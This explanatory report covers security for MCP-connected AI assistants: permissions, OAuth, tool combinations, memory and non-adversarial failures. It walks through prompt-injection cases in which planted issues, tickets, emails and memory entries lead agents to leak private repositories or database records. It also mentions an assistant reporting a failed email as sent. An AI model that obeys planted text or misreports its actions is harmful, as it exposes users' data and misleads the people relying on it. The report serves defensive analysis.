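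The revision also gives official status to MCP Apps, interactive panels such as forms and dashboards that a server can display inside an AI application. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that an attacker could use one of the server's tools to store a malicious script, which would run when another user opened the panel. Web developers have long prevented such attacks by removing or disabling scripts in stored text, so a server that fails to do this has an ordinary implementation flaw.

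MCP requires the application to isolate each panel, which should stop a script from taking over the whole application. The script could still read what the panel displays and send it to the attacker, or show the user a fake password request. A malicious server can display the same request without exploiting any flaw, so better code in honest servers would not prevent it. The user would see the request inside an application they trust.

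## Excessive permissions and borrowed authority

Attackers can reach an assistant through a planted email, a misleading tool description or a bug in a connector. The damage they can then do depends largely on the assistant's permissions. A permission is excessive when the task does not need it, even if the user is entitled to it. For example, an employee may be allowed to delete meetings, but an assistant that only answers questions about the calendar does not need that permission.

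The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, gives two more examples: a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

The assistant's permissions can exceed what a task requires in several ways. It may have too many tools, as when the database tools stay available while it moves a meeting. A tool it needs may have too broad a scope, so that a token for changing one event also permits deleting the whole calendar. A permission may last too long. For example, a login granted for a one-off clean-up of customer records in March may still work in October. The assistant may also act under the wrong identity. If the company gave it an administrator's account, every employee who typed a request would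 borrow the administrator's rights.

Fixing one of these faults can leave the others in place. If the host hides the delete tool from the model, the token still has permission to delete events, so anyone who steals the token can delete them.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires, a rule they called least privilege. Its main purpose was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, though it also limits what an attacker can do with a program.

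Norm Hardy described a related problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company that sold computer time had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could also name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

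A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. Least privilege would have helped in Hardy's example, where a compiler needed to write only to a statistics file, but a user could still have named that file and made the compiler overwrite it. Hardy's remedy was for users to pass the compiler both a file's name and their own right to write to it, so that the compiler never used its own authority on their behalf.

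In the office example, the supplier has no login for the customer database, but the assistant does. If the supplier's email leads the assistant to query the database, the database accepts the company's login and returns the records. Hardy's remedy is harder to apply here. The compiler received the file name as a separate value, so a programmer could attach the user's rights to it, but the assistant's call doesn't record which text in its context prompted it.

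### GitHub, Supabase and Asana

GitHub hosts software projects in public or private repositories, and anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers planted instructions in an issue and then, acting as the repository's owner, asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the owner's private repositories and published what it found in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could see. The leaked details came from a demonstration account and included the names of private projects, a planned move to South America and a salary.

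The agent could read the private repositories because GitHub's MCP server acts under the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), criticises this blanket access but attributes the leak to "malicious or compromised tools". However, the researchers used only trusted tools and the server had no bug, so vetting servers more carefully would not have helped. A token limited to the public repository, which GitHub offers, would have prevented the agent from reading the private ones.

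The gap between the task and the agent's permissions was even wider in the demonstration involving Supabase, which provides databases for software developers. General Analysis, a security company, imagined a customer who submits a support ticket containing instructions. A developer then asks the agent in Cursor to list the latest tickets. The agent follows the instructions, reads private data from the database and writes it into the ticket thread, where the customer can see it.

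Willison (2025) reports in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that the agent used an account exempt from row-level security, the rules that determine which rows of a table each user may see. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* compares the permissions of each role: customers could only create their own tickets and messages, support staff could read and answer tickets but not open sensitive tables, and the agent could run any command on any table. The agent therefore had far more power than the support staff.

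Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replied that no customer had reportedly suffered such a leak and that MCP does not bypass row-level security, but acknowledged that the server had run with higher privileges in this case. The two descriptions are compatible because row-level security stayed in force but did not apply to the account the agent used. Supabase had tried wrapping query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands in them, which reduced the risk but did not remove it.

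Supabase also offers a read-only mode, which would have stopped the agent from writing the stolen data into the ticket, but not from reading it and sending it out through another connection. The company's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, meaning the live records of real customers.

Data can also reach the wrong people without any injection. Asana, which makes work-management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025. According to UpGuard (2025), it found a bug on 4 June that could have shown one organisation's data to users in another, and took the server offline. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate that the bug affected about 1,000 customers and lists comments and uploaded files among the data at risk. There was no sign of an attack, or that anyone had looked at another organisation's data. SANS's *NewsBites* reported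 that Asana kept the server offline until 17 June and reset every connection.

Asana's server had legitimate access to many customers' data and had to give each customer only their own. No customer could have prevented the bug, but it could expose only data that the connected user had permission to access. An organisation that had connected a user with narrow permissions therefore had less data at risk. Saltzer and Schroeder had this kind of accident in mind.

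The six agencies' guidance also describes a hypothetical purchasing agent. To avoid delays, an organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. These actions appear in the logs as the trusted agent's own, which delays discovery.

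In another Australian Signals Directorate scenario, an employee asks an agent to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The employee has no right to delete logs, but the agent does, and it deletes them. A filter for retrieved content would not prevent this, because no outside text is involved. The system would have to check the employee's rights as well as the agent's.

### How MCP authorization works

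MCP's authorization rules build on OAuth. They are optional, but a server that follows them works roughly as follows when the office assistant first connects to the mail server:

1. The client contacts the mail server without a token. The server refuses the request and tells the client where to find the authorization server, the system that issues tokens. It should also list the scopes the client needs.
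2. The client opens the authorization server's page in the employee's browser and states which MCP server it wants to use. The employee signs in and consents to the scopes.
3. The authorization server sends back a code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client must also present a secret that it created before the sign-in, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it.
4. The client sends the token with every request. The mail server checks that the token is valid, that its scope covers the operation and that the mail server is its audience, the service that may accept it.
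5. If the scope is too narrow, the mail server refuses and names what is missing. The client can then ask the employee to approve a new token, a procedure known as step-up authorization.

The audience check prevents a token issued for one service from being used to access another. Suppose the company also connects a malicious note-taking server. If the mail server accepted tokens issued for other services, the note-taking server could use the token it received to read the company's mail.

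Many MCP servers pass requests on to another service. A mail connector, for example, may call the email provider's programming interface. The easiest way to build such a server is to accept whatever token the client sends and forward it to the other service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids this practice, known as token passthrough. The server must reject tokens that were not issued for it and get a separate token for the service it calls.

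According to the Model Context Protocol best practices, forwarding a token would undermine several protections. The provider may limit or monitor requests according to which program the token belongs to, and a forwarded token bypasses those controls. The provider's logs may then show the wrong source, which makes a theft harder to investigate. Someone with a stolen token could also extract data through the connector. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use it at the others.

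Glama's *ADR-005*, a design record for a server that connects to the file-sharing software Nextcloud, describes how the server had made this mistake by passing its own tokens directly to Nextcloud. The planned fix offered two modes. One exchanges each token for a separate Nextcloud token, and the other, the default, uses tokens with both services in their audience. The default is more convenient but keeps the services less separate, since a thief could use a single token at either one.

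A server can also become a confused deputy during sign-in, before any model is involved. Suppose the server uses one fixed identity with an email provider for all of its clients. An employee approves the server once, and the provider records the approval in a browser cookie. An attacker then registers a malicious client with the server and sends the employee a link. When the employee clicks it, the provider finds the cookie and skips the consent page. The server then sends an authorization code to the attacker, who can exchange it for access to the employee's account. To prevent this, MCP's rules call for the server to get the user's consent separately for each client.

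All of this establishes that a program has the right to make a request. It would not have stopped the GitHub attack, in which the agent used a genuine token within its scope and at the right server.

### Changes from revision to revision

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no authorization framework at first, and its maintainers have added authorization rules in every revision since. The table draws on the protocol's changelogs and *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026).

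| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None; developers devised their own |
| March 2025 | A first framework, based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server for which they want a token; servers formally take the role of checking tokens |
| November 2025 | Clients can request further scopes as they need them; a new way for clients to identify themselves |
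| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorization server sent a response, if the response names one; the older method of registering clients is deprecated |

The June 2025 change addressed the risk that malicious servers might obtain tokens for other services. The July 2026 check addresses a mix-up attack, which is possible because one MCP client typically uses many authorization servers. An attacker who controls one of these servers tries to make the client send it a code that an honest server issued. Before the sign-in, the client now records which authorization server it is using, and it later compares that record with the server named in the response. The secret from step 3 does not prevent this attack, because the client would send it to the attacker along with the code.

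The check works only if the honest authorization server includes its name, which the Model Context Protocol rules recommend but do not yet require. The maintainers expect to require it in a future revision.

The other July change affects how an authorization server identifies a client. Under the older method, dynamic client registration, a client could register itself automatically and receive an identifier. Under the new method, the identifier is the web address of a file containing the client's details. This ties a client's claimed identity to a domain that its developer controls. A malicious program on the user's computer may still be able to impersonate a well-known client, because the file can't prove which local program will receive the authorization code.

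Dhamsania warns that servers from MCP's first year probably rest on assumptions that the specification has since abandoned. Servers can fall behind the specification for several reasons. Authorization is optional, so a server without it can still exchange valid messages. Deprecated features keep working for at least a year. Some newer protections also depend on the authorization server, which another company may run. The NSA also points out that many popular servers are no longer maintained.

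WorkOS (2026), which sells sign-in software, wrote in September that two old requirements were still commonly unmet: the audience check and the rule that clients name the server they want a token for. Suppliers can catch up, as Asana appears to have done; it says that tokens for its current MCP server work only with that server.

The rules remain weakest on how long permissions last. In May 2026, the NSA complained that MCP recommended expiry and rotation of tokens without requiring them. Under the July 2026 rules, authorization servers still only "SHOULD" issue short-lived tokens. Short lifetimes also add little protection if the server does not check the token on every request. Kale (2026) notes in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that MCP has had no sessions since July, so a company cannot check a client once at the start of a session and must check every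 request. Saltzer and Schroeder had earlier recommended the same for every access to a protected file.

### Why permissions end up too broad

Sometimes a service offers only broad permissions, so an employee who wants the assistant to move one meeting has to let it change the whole calendar. In September 2025, Supabase was still planning tokens that could be limited to particular tools and data. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no agreed way for a server to advertise a separate scope for each tool or document, and its maintainers list this as a matter for discussion.

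People also grant broad permissions because it makes set-up easier. A missing permission produces an error that somebody has to investigate, while an unnecessary one causes no visible trouble. The maintainers' list of common mistakes includes using scopes such as "full-access" and bundling unrelated privileges to avoid later prompts.

MCP's rules can contribute to excessive permissions. If a server does not specify which scopes a request needs, the client should ask for every scope the server lists. The maintainers reason that a general-purpose client lacks enough information about each service to choose scopes, so the authorization server and the user can decide on the consent page. This works well only if the server lists few scopes, as the rules intend, or if users read the page and can refuse some of the scopes. A user facing a long list may abandon the connection or approve everything.

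Step-up authorization lets a client start with few permissions and request more when it needs them. When the client requests a new scope, it should also request all the earlier ones again, to keep permissions it may need for other work. Servers should accept tokens with fewer scopes, but the procedure does not remove permissions when a task is finished. An assistant that starts with permission to read one calendar could therefore accumulate the permissions for every task anyone has given it since.

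The hardest cause to remove is that nobody knows in advance which permissions an agent will need. Developers can list the permissions a conventional program uses because they wrote its steps, but an agent chooses its steps while it works. With the supplier's meeting, the need to search the mailbox became clear only halfway through the task.

### What narrow permissions cost

The assistant could have handled the supplier's meeting with far narrower permissions than it had. Some developers object that narrow permissions make an agent useless, because its value lies in handling requests that nobody planned for.

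| Permission the assistant has | What the request needs |
|---|---|
| Read and change all events | Read the calendar and change one event |
| Read all mail | Read the supplier's messages |
| Send mail to anyone | Send one message to the supplier |
| Read and change customer records | Nothing |

With only the permissions on the right, the assistant could not have exposed the customer database or written to a stranger, even if an email had led it to try. It could still have been misused within those limits. For example, a hostile instruction in the supplier's email might lead it to reply with private notes from the calendar, since the task requires it to read the calendar and write to the supplier.

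The Supabase case is also evidence against the objection. Support staff read and answered tickets every day without access to the sensitive tables, so an agent doing the same work could have used their role. Listing tickets did not require full rights, but the developer's agent had them because of how someone had set up the connection. Developers could often build and test software just as well with a copy of the database containing invented or anonymised records.

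The objection is more convincing for open-ended work. An agent investigating why an online shop is losing orders may need the code, the logs and some customer records, and nobody can say which until it has started. Invariant Labs argues that ordinary token permissions are often too rigid for agents, and proposes rules that a separate program applies during the work. Its example rule lets an agent use any repository, but only one per session. The company sells such a program, and its claim that the rule maintains "full functionality" is true only for jobs within a single repository. A developer who wants to copy a fix from one repository to another would need another way to do it.

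When Maloyan and Namiot banned transfers between servers, agents failed about a third of the tasks they could otherwise complete. But the ban applied to every task, including those that needed a transfer. Removing only the permissions a task never uses does not stop an agent from completing it.

As a compromise, step-up authorization lets an assistant request more access when a task turns out to need it, but the requests interrupt the user. The maintainers let servers request either only the scope for the current operation or related scopes as well, and they recommend including the related scopes to save the user further prompts. However, an attack can also trigger a request for more access. If a planted instruction leads the assistant to try the customer database, the employee will see a genuine consent page from the company's own authorization server and will have to work out why moving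 a meeting requires database access.

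## Why combinations of connections are riskier than each alone

A permission that is harmless in one assistant can be dangerous in another, depending on what else the assistant can do. If the office assistant could only read the customer database, an outsider could not use it to steal the records, because that also requires a way to get instructions into the assistant's context and a way to get the data out.

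To do harm, an attack usually needs a model that takes in untrusted text, can reach private data, and can send something out or change something. These abilities often come from different connections, so a company can review each connection separately, find nothing wrong, and still end up with an assistant that leaks data.

### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", gave the pattern a name in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An attacker can easily steal data, Willison argued, from an agent that combines three things:

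- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally "in a way that could be used to steal your data".

These conditions are broad. External communication includes any web request, even one that only loads an image, and any link the user might click. A single connection can also meet all three conditions, as GitHub's MCP server did in the attack on private repositories. A mailbox almost always does, because strangers can write to it, it contains private correspondence, and it can send mail.

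Willison listed more than a dozen products with this weakness, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data left. No supplier can do that for users who combine tools from several companies, as MCP encourages them to do. Willison argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three ingredients, and the route out is generally the easiest.

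### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) builds on the trifecta and on an older rule for the Chromium browser project. Since 2019, Chromium's developers have tried to combine no more than two of these three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, 2025, *Chromium Docs*). Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session. The table compares these properties with Willison's conditions.

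| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Exposure to untrusted content | [A] Can process untrustworthy inputs |
| What is at stake | Access to private data | [B] Can access sensitive systems or private data |
| Effect | Can communicate externally in a way that could steal data | [C] Can change state or communicate externally |
| Applies to | The agent's whole set of tools | One session |
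| If all three are present | Avoid the combination | Require human approval or another reliable check |

"Changing state" means altering something, such as a meeting or a customer record. A session here is a stretch of work with one context, and each new session starts with an empty context. These sessions are unrelated to the protocol sessions that MCP removed in July 2026.

Because of these differences, the trifecta covers only data theft, while Meta's rule also covers an agent that deletes files or makes payments. Meta's rule is also more permissive, since an agent may keep all three properties if somebody checks its actions.

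The employee's request about the supplier's meeting needs all three properties in one session, as does Meta's own example, a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot. Meta suggests three ways to make Email-Bot comply with the rule. It could process mail only from trustworthy senders, work without access to anything sensitive, or send mail only when the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. The employee's request requires both private data and mail from outsiders, so the wholesaler would have to control what the assistant sends and changes.

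An agent may also move from one pair of properties to another during a session. Meta's example is an agent that first browses the web without access to internal systems, then gains that access and permanently loses the ability to communicate. The order matters because if the agent read the internal systems first, the private data would still be in its context when it opened a hostile web page. Even when browsing comes first, any hostile page stays in the context, so the agent must also lose the ability to change anything important in the internal systems.

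### Counting paths in the office assistant

If an assistant has *a* untrusted sources, *b* private stores and *c* outward channels, an attacker has

*a* × *b* × *c*

possible paths for stealing data, because any source can supply the instructions, any store can supply the data and any channel can carry it out. The table applies this to the office assistant. It assumes that only employees write customer records and that the calendar sends invitations and updates to guests outside the company.

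| Connection | Untrusted sources | Private stores | Outward channels | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mailbox alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Customer database alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All three together | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |

Used separately, the connections create two paths in total. Used together, they create twelve, so ten exist only because of the combination. The database creates no path on its own, but four of the twelve run through it because either source can lead the assistant to it and either channel can carry the records out.

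The effect of a further connection depends on which parts it adds:

- A read-only archive of documents written by employees adds a private store, giving 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 paths.
- A tool that opens web pages adds an untrusted source and an outward channel, because a web address can carry data. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
- A second mailbox adds one of each, giving 3 × 4 × 3 = 36.

Removing parts likewise reduces the number of paths. Disconnecting the database cuts it from twelve to eight. Closing one of the two outward channels instead cuts it to six, but this helps less than it seems because an attacker needs only one path. Closing both channels cuts it to zero.

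Twelve paths do not make theft twelve times as likely as one, because the same model reads the text on every path, and if it ignores the planted instruction, the attack fails on all of them. The paths also differ in value to a thief, who would gain more from the customer records than from a list of meetings. The count is most useful for comparing designs and for checking whether any of the three numbers is zero. It may be too low, because the list of channels behind it may omit routes like those ReLeak used.

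### Parasitic toolchains

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a "parasitic toolchain" attack, in which planted text leads an agent to chain together legitimate tools: one that takes in the text, one that reads private data and one that sends the data out. The attacker does not need a malicious server or a bug in a legitimate one. The paper measures how often public MCP servers provide each of these capabilities.

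The researchers collected 1,360 servers offering 12,230 tools. A language model read the tool descriptions, and three reviewers checked its judgments. This left 5,666 tools that seemed able to play at least one of the three roles. The researchers then ran these in the code editor Cursor and confirmed that 1,062, or 8.7% of all the tools, could do so.

| Role | Tools | Servers with at least one such tool |
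|---|---|---|
| Takes in outside text | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |
| At least one role | 1,062 | 370 |
| All three roles | 2 | 2 |

A tool in the table is not necessarily faulty. A tool for opening web pages, for example, has to take in outside text. Only two servers could support the whole attack alone (last row), but the other rows give 128 × 155 × 96, or about 1.9 million, ways to pick a server for each role.

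The true numbers are probably higher, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers could not easily obtain, and others needed complicated software or did not run reliably. The count of two complete servers looks especially low. Among 54 servers for email and other communication, Zhao and colleagues counted nine that read private data but only three that take in outside text, even though private messages usually include some from outsiders.

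The researchers also tested whether such chains work. They built ten chains from popular tools and ran each one ten times, giving Cursor an ordinary request to fetch a web page or read a message that contained planted instructions. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, and the attack succeeded in 36 of the 100 trials. The most successful chain, which opened a web page, read a local file and sent an email, worked eight times out of ten. Another used only a server for Microsoft 365 mail and worked three times, which confirms that a mailbox can fill all three roles.

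The chain that never worked combined tools for reading web pages, looking up work plans and naming folders in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues think the tools were too unrelated for the model to combine naturally. Simply counting paths would give this chain the same weight as the others, so it overstates the danger from unrelated tools.

The choice of model made a bigger difference. In a further test with one chain, three styles of planted text and five applications, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts. DeepSeek-R1 leaked data in 45 of 60 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 53 of 75. The planted text was not adapted to each model, so the first two results are weak evidence that those models would resist a determined attacker. But they show that connections can make theft possible without theft being frequent.

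The applications ran every tool call without asking for approval, which makes the attacks easier than they would be against a careful user. But Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic figures that put full automatic approval at about 20% among new users and over 40% among experienced ones.

### Pynt's 92% figure

In July 2025, Pynt (2025) reported that using one MCP server carries a 9% "exploitation risk", which rises above 50% with three servers and reaches 92% with ten. VentureBeat repeated the ten-server figure as "a 92% probability of exploitation". Pynt sells security software for AI agents and the APIs they use, so it benefits if companies find the number alarming.

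Pynt examined 281 MCP setups for two properties: whether they accepted input from untrusted sources, such as email or web pages, and whether they offered a sensitive capability, ranging from basic file operations to running code. It reported that 13% accepted untrusted input, 72% offered a sensitive capability and 9% did both. It called a setup with both properties "high risk", though the figures do not measure attacks. According to *MCP Poses Security Risks*, a DeepLearning.AI summary, Pynt did not disclose how it calculated the figures for several servers.

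Treating the servers as independent gives a much lower result. If each had a 9% chance of being exploitable, the chance that at least one of ten was exploitable would be 1 − 0.91^10, or about 61%. A higher figure requires assuming that two servers can together create a risk that neither has alone. For example, one might accept the untrusted input while the other supplies the sensitive capability.

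Suppose someone picks *n* servers at random. Let *U* be the share of servers that accept untrusted input, *S* the share with a sensitive capability and *N* the share with neither. The chance that the set includes both properties, on one server or on two, is

1 − (1 − *U*)^*n* − (1 − *S*)^*n* + *N*^*n*.

The formula subtracts the sets that lack untrusted input and the sets that lack a sensitive capability, then adds back the sets that lack both because it subtracted them twice.

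Pynt's figures match this formula if 13% of servers have only untrusted input, 72% have only a sensitive capability and 9% have both. Then *U* is 22%, *S* is 81% and *N* is 6%. But Pynt's wording suggests that the 13% and 72% are totals that already include the 9%. In that case, *N* would be 24% and the formula would give lower results.

| Servers | Pynt's figure | Independent 9% risks | Both properties present, 9% counted separately | Both properties present, 9% included in totals |
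|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 25% | 52% | 33% |
| 5 | 71% | 38% | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 61% | 92% | 75% |

Pynt very likely used this calculation or an equivalent one, since all five figures match. Either Pynt described the percentages misleadingly, or it counted the 9% twice and the figure for ten servers should be about 75%.

Whichever is right, the result is the chance that ten randomly chosen servers include both properties, not the chance that anyone will attack them or that an attack will succeed. Yosef's *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* labels the figures "high risk", which describes them more accurately than "exploitation risk".

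Companies also don't choose servers at random, and a company can check its own list of servers for both properties instead of relying on an average. The office assistant has both as soon as someone connects the mailbox, even though Pynt's figure for one server is only 9%.

Pynt's general point about combinations holds despite these problems. Pynt describes agents in which an email tool received a message crafted by an attacker and a code interpreter ran the attacker's code. The attack needed both tools, because the email tool could not run code and the interpreter had no contact with outsiders.

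### Harm with only two ingredients

An attack that deletes a week's meetings requires only untrusted text and the ability to change the calendar. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) therefore uses separate tests for leaks of sensitive data and for unauthorised actions, such as sending messages, altering records or transferring money.

Paths to unwanted actions need a separate count from routes for stealing data, because closing every data-theft route would still leave an attacker able to alter the calendar and the customer database. The assistant has two untrusted sources and can act through three systems, by changing meetings, sending mail or altering customer records, so outside text can cause an unwanted action in 2 × 3 = 6 ways.

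Some combinations of two connections can cause more harm than a data leak. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that reads a shared chat channel and can also run commands. A message planted in the channel could lead the agent to give an attacker control of the user's computer.

The trifecta does not cover such cases, and it was unclear at first whether Meta's rule did. Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe". In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) praised the rule for including changes of state but objected that an agent that processes untrusted input and can change state can do harm without access to any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, for example inside an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the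 label from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule more complicated than choosing two of three properties. If the calendar matters to the company, an assistant with permission to change it has both B and C. Any agent that reads outside text and can change something important therefore has all three properties and needs supervision.

Untrusted text and private data can together cause harm even when the assistant can't send or change anything. A planted email might lead it to give an employee the wrong bank details for a supplier, and the employee might then pay the wrong account. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't protect against misinformation in an agent's answers.

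Counting private stores can understate the risk, because harmless facts can become sensitive when combined. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of a person's name, location and schedule, each from a different source. A company might classify all three sources as public and count no private stores, although a stalker could combine the facts to find that person.

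### Trusted sources that quote untrusted ones

It is also easy to miscount untrusted sources, because a trusted person or system can pass on a stranger's words. For example, an employee might forward a customer's email to a colleague or paste part of it into the notes on a customer record. If the assistant treats mail from colleagues as safe, it will treat the customer's text as safe too.

The count of 12 paths for the office assistant is correct only if employees write all the text in the customer records. If they sometimes paste in text from customers, the database becomes a third untrusted source and the count rises to 18, even though nobody has added a connection or changed a permission.

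*Unsafe by Flow* (2026) treats the risk of combining connections as a problem of tracking data through MCP servers. A non-malicious server may fetch text from a web page or remote database and return it as its own output, and that output can affect which tools the model calls next. Checking who runs the server therefore reveals little about who wrote the text it returns.

Meta's example of a coding agent with access to internal systems relies on "author-lineage", which filters material by who wrote it. This works on forwarded mail only if the record of authorship stays attached to the quoted passage. A filter that checks only the sender would accept an outsider's text forwarded by a colleague. A stricter filter that rejected everything with an outside author in its history would block much of an office's ordinary correspondence. Meta's design includes human review to restore wrongly excluded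 material.

### Memory that carries text between sessions

Many assistants now have persistent memory, which stores information from one session and retrieves it in later ones. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that agents with long-term memory tend to keep every interaction, including material from untrusted sources such as email.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through memory, gives a precise account of how the text travels. Let *M*_*t* be the contents of memory after session *t*. Before each session, the system retrieves material from the memory left by the previous one, guided by the new task *x*_*t*:

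*c*_*t* = ρ(*M*_(*t*−1), *x*_*t*),

where ρ is the retrieval method. The attacker adds text to a single tool result in one session and controls nothing afterwards. The text becomes part of that session's record, the system may save it to memory, and any later session may retrieve it.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack in which a document, web page or code repository leads an assistant to store a false memory about its user. The assistant stored it up to 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5 and up to 95% with Kimi-K2.6. These rates cover only storing the memory. The attack does harm only if the assistant also retrieves the memory in a later conversation and acts on it.

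Memory that persists between sessions creates a gap in any rule that applies to one session at a time. Suppose that on Monday the office assistant reads the supplier's email but cannot send or change anything. It saves a note that the supplier's reports should go to a new address, which came from the attacker. On Thursday, in a fresh session, the assistant can read the customer database and send mail but has no access to incoming messages. Each session has only two of Meta's three properties. But if the assistant retrieves the note on Thursday, the attacker's text enters a session that can read customer records and send them out.

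Starting with an empty context does not help if the system then fills it from memory. Once an outsider's text has entered the memory, the memory is an untrusted source, so Thursday's session may have paths even though it appears to have no untrusted sources.

Meta's post does not mention memory. Counting a saved note as a change of state would close this gap, because Monday's session would then have all three properties and somebody would have to approve the note. But the assistant would remember less or interrupt its user more often. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports the same conflict across memory systems. Freely saving and retrieving material improves an agent's performance on long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities, and existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover these attacks.

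## Failures that need no attacker

The office assistant can also fail when nobody is attacking it. The table sorts these failures into six classes, which need different responses. For example, repeating a call may get past a brief outage but won't correct a misunderstanding about what the employee wanted.

| Failure | Example in the office | Does repeating the call help? |
|---|---|---|
| The service is down or slow | The mail server does not respond | Often, if the operation is safe to repeat |
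| The connector or its data format has changed | The calendar now requires a time zone with every date | Only after the model or a developer adapts the call |
| Data are stale or incomplete | A mail search returns 20 messages and leaves out the supplier's latest | Only if the new search is fuller or more recent |
| The model picks the wrong tool or arguments | The assistant moves a meeting with a different supplier | Only if the model corrects the call |
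| The model misreports a failed call as a success | The mail server returns an error, but the assistant's summary says the email went out | Perhaps, but nobody knows that it needs repeating |
| The action is correct but unwanted | The assistant frees a meeting room by cancelling a colleague's booking | No |

### Services that fail or change

Public MCP servers often stop working. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested remote servers from 1,869 code repositories every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. The researchers blame compatibility problems after updates, but they inferred this from general error messages, which can have other causes. A company that uses a few established suppliers should see fewer outages.

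Servers that keep working also change. Liu and colleagues compared successive versions of 515 servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. A conventional program may fail outright when a tool changes, whereas a model can read the new description and adapt. To test how well models do this, the researchers had a language model make realistic changes to 123 servers. For example, it added a minimum-price setting to a tool for finding train tickets.

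Task performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. New and modified tools lowered performance the most, while removing redundant tools made almost no difference. Both models now have successors, which may adapt better.

Data change even more often than tools do. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) reran 246 recorded sequences of tool calls on live servers. Of the 938 calls that finished, 33% produced the same result as before. Almost all the rest worked but returned something different. Another 320 calls failed for reasons the researchers could not determine, possibly including brief network faults.

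A tool can correctly return different results over time, as a search for recent papers should, but the assistant may act on an outdated result. For example, it might find a free meeting room at 9:00 and book it at 9:05, after a colleague has taken it. Since July 2026, servers can specify how long clients may reuse a stored resource, such as the contents of a file, but if a server sets this period too long, the assistant works from old data.

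The July 2026 revision of MCP also created compatibility problems. Servers that relied on session identifiers now need another way to keep track of unfinished work. The release candidate announcement from the Model Context Protocol (2026) lists smaller changes too. The revision changes the error code for a missing resource, so a client that looks for the old code may not recognise the error. Developers who used Tasks, an experimental feature for long-running jobs, have to move to its new version.

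Older clients and servers can keep using an earlier version of the protocol until both sides support the new one, according to *Stateless MCP*, a post on a developer's blog. This helps because even large suppliers may lag. Anthropic was still adding support to its Claude products on the day of the release. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that MCP previously had no formal policy on removing features, so breaking changes could arrive without warning. Developers now get at least twelve months' notice, so future changes should cause less disruption.

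### Ten calls in a row

Small error rates add up over a long task. If a task takes ten tool calls and each independently succeeds 98% of the time, all ten succeed about 82% of the time (0.98^10).

Suppose the application now checks each result and retries a failed call once. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt works and *d* the share of failures that the check detects. A call then succeeds with probability

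*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*.

The first term covers calls that work on the first attempt, and the second covers calls that fail, are caught by the check, and work on the second attempt.

| Failures the check detects | Success rate per call | Success rate for ten calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.00% | 81.7% |
| Half | 98.98% | 90.3% |
| 80% | 99.57% | 95.8% |
| All | 99.96% | 99.6% |

The quality of the check therefore matters. The application can easily check whether a meeting has moved by reading the calendar entry again. Checking whether the assistant moved the right meeting is harder, because the application would have to know which one the employee meant.

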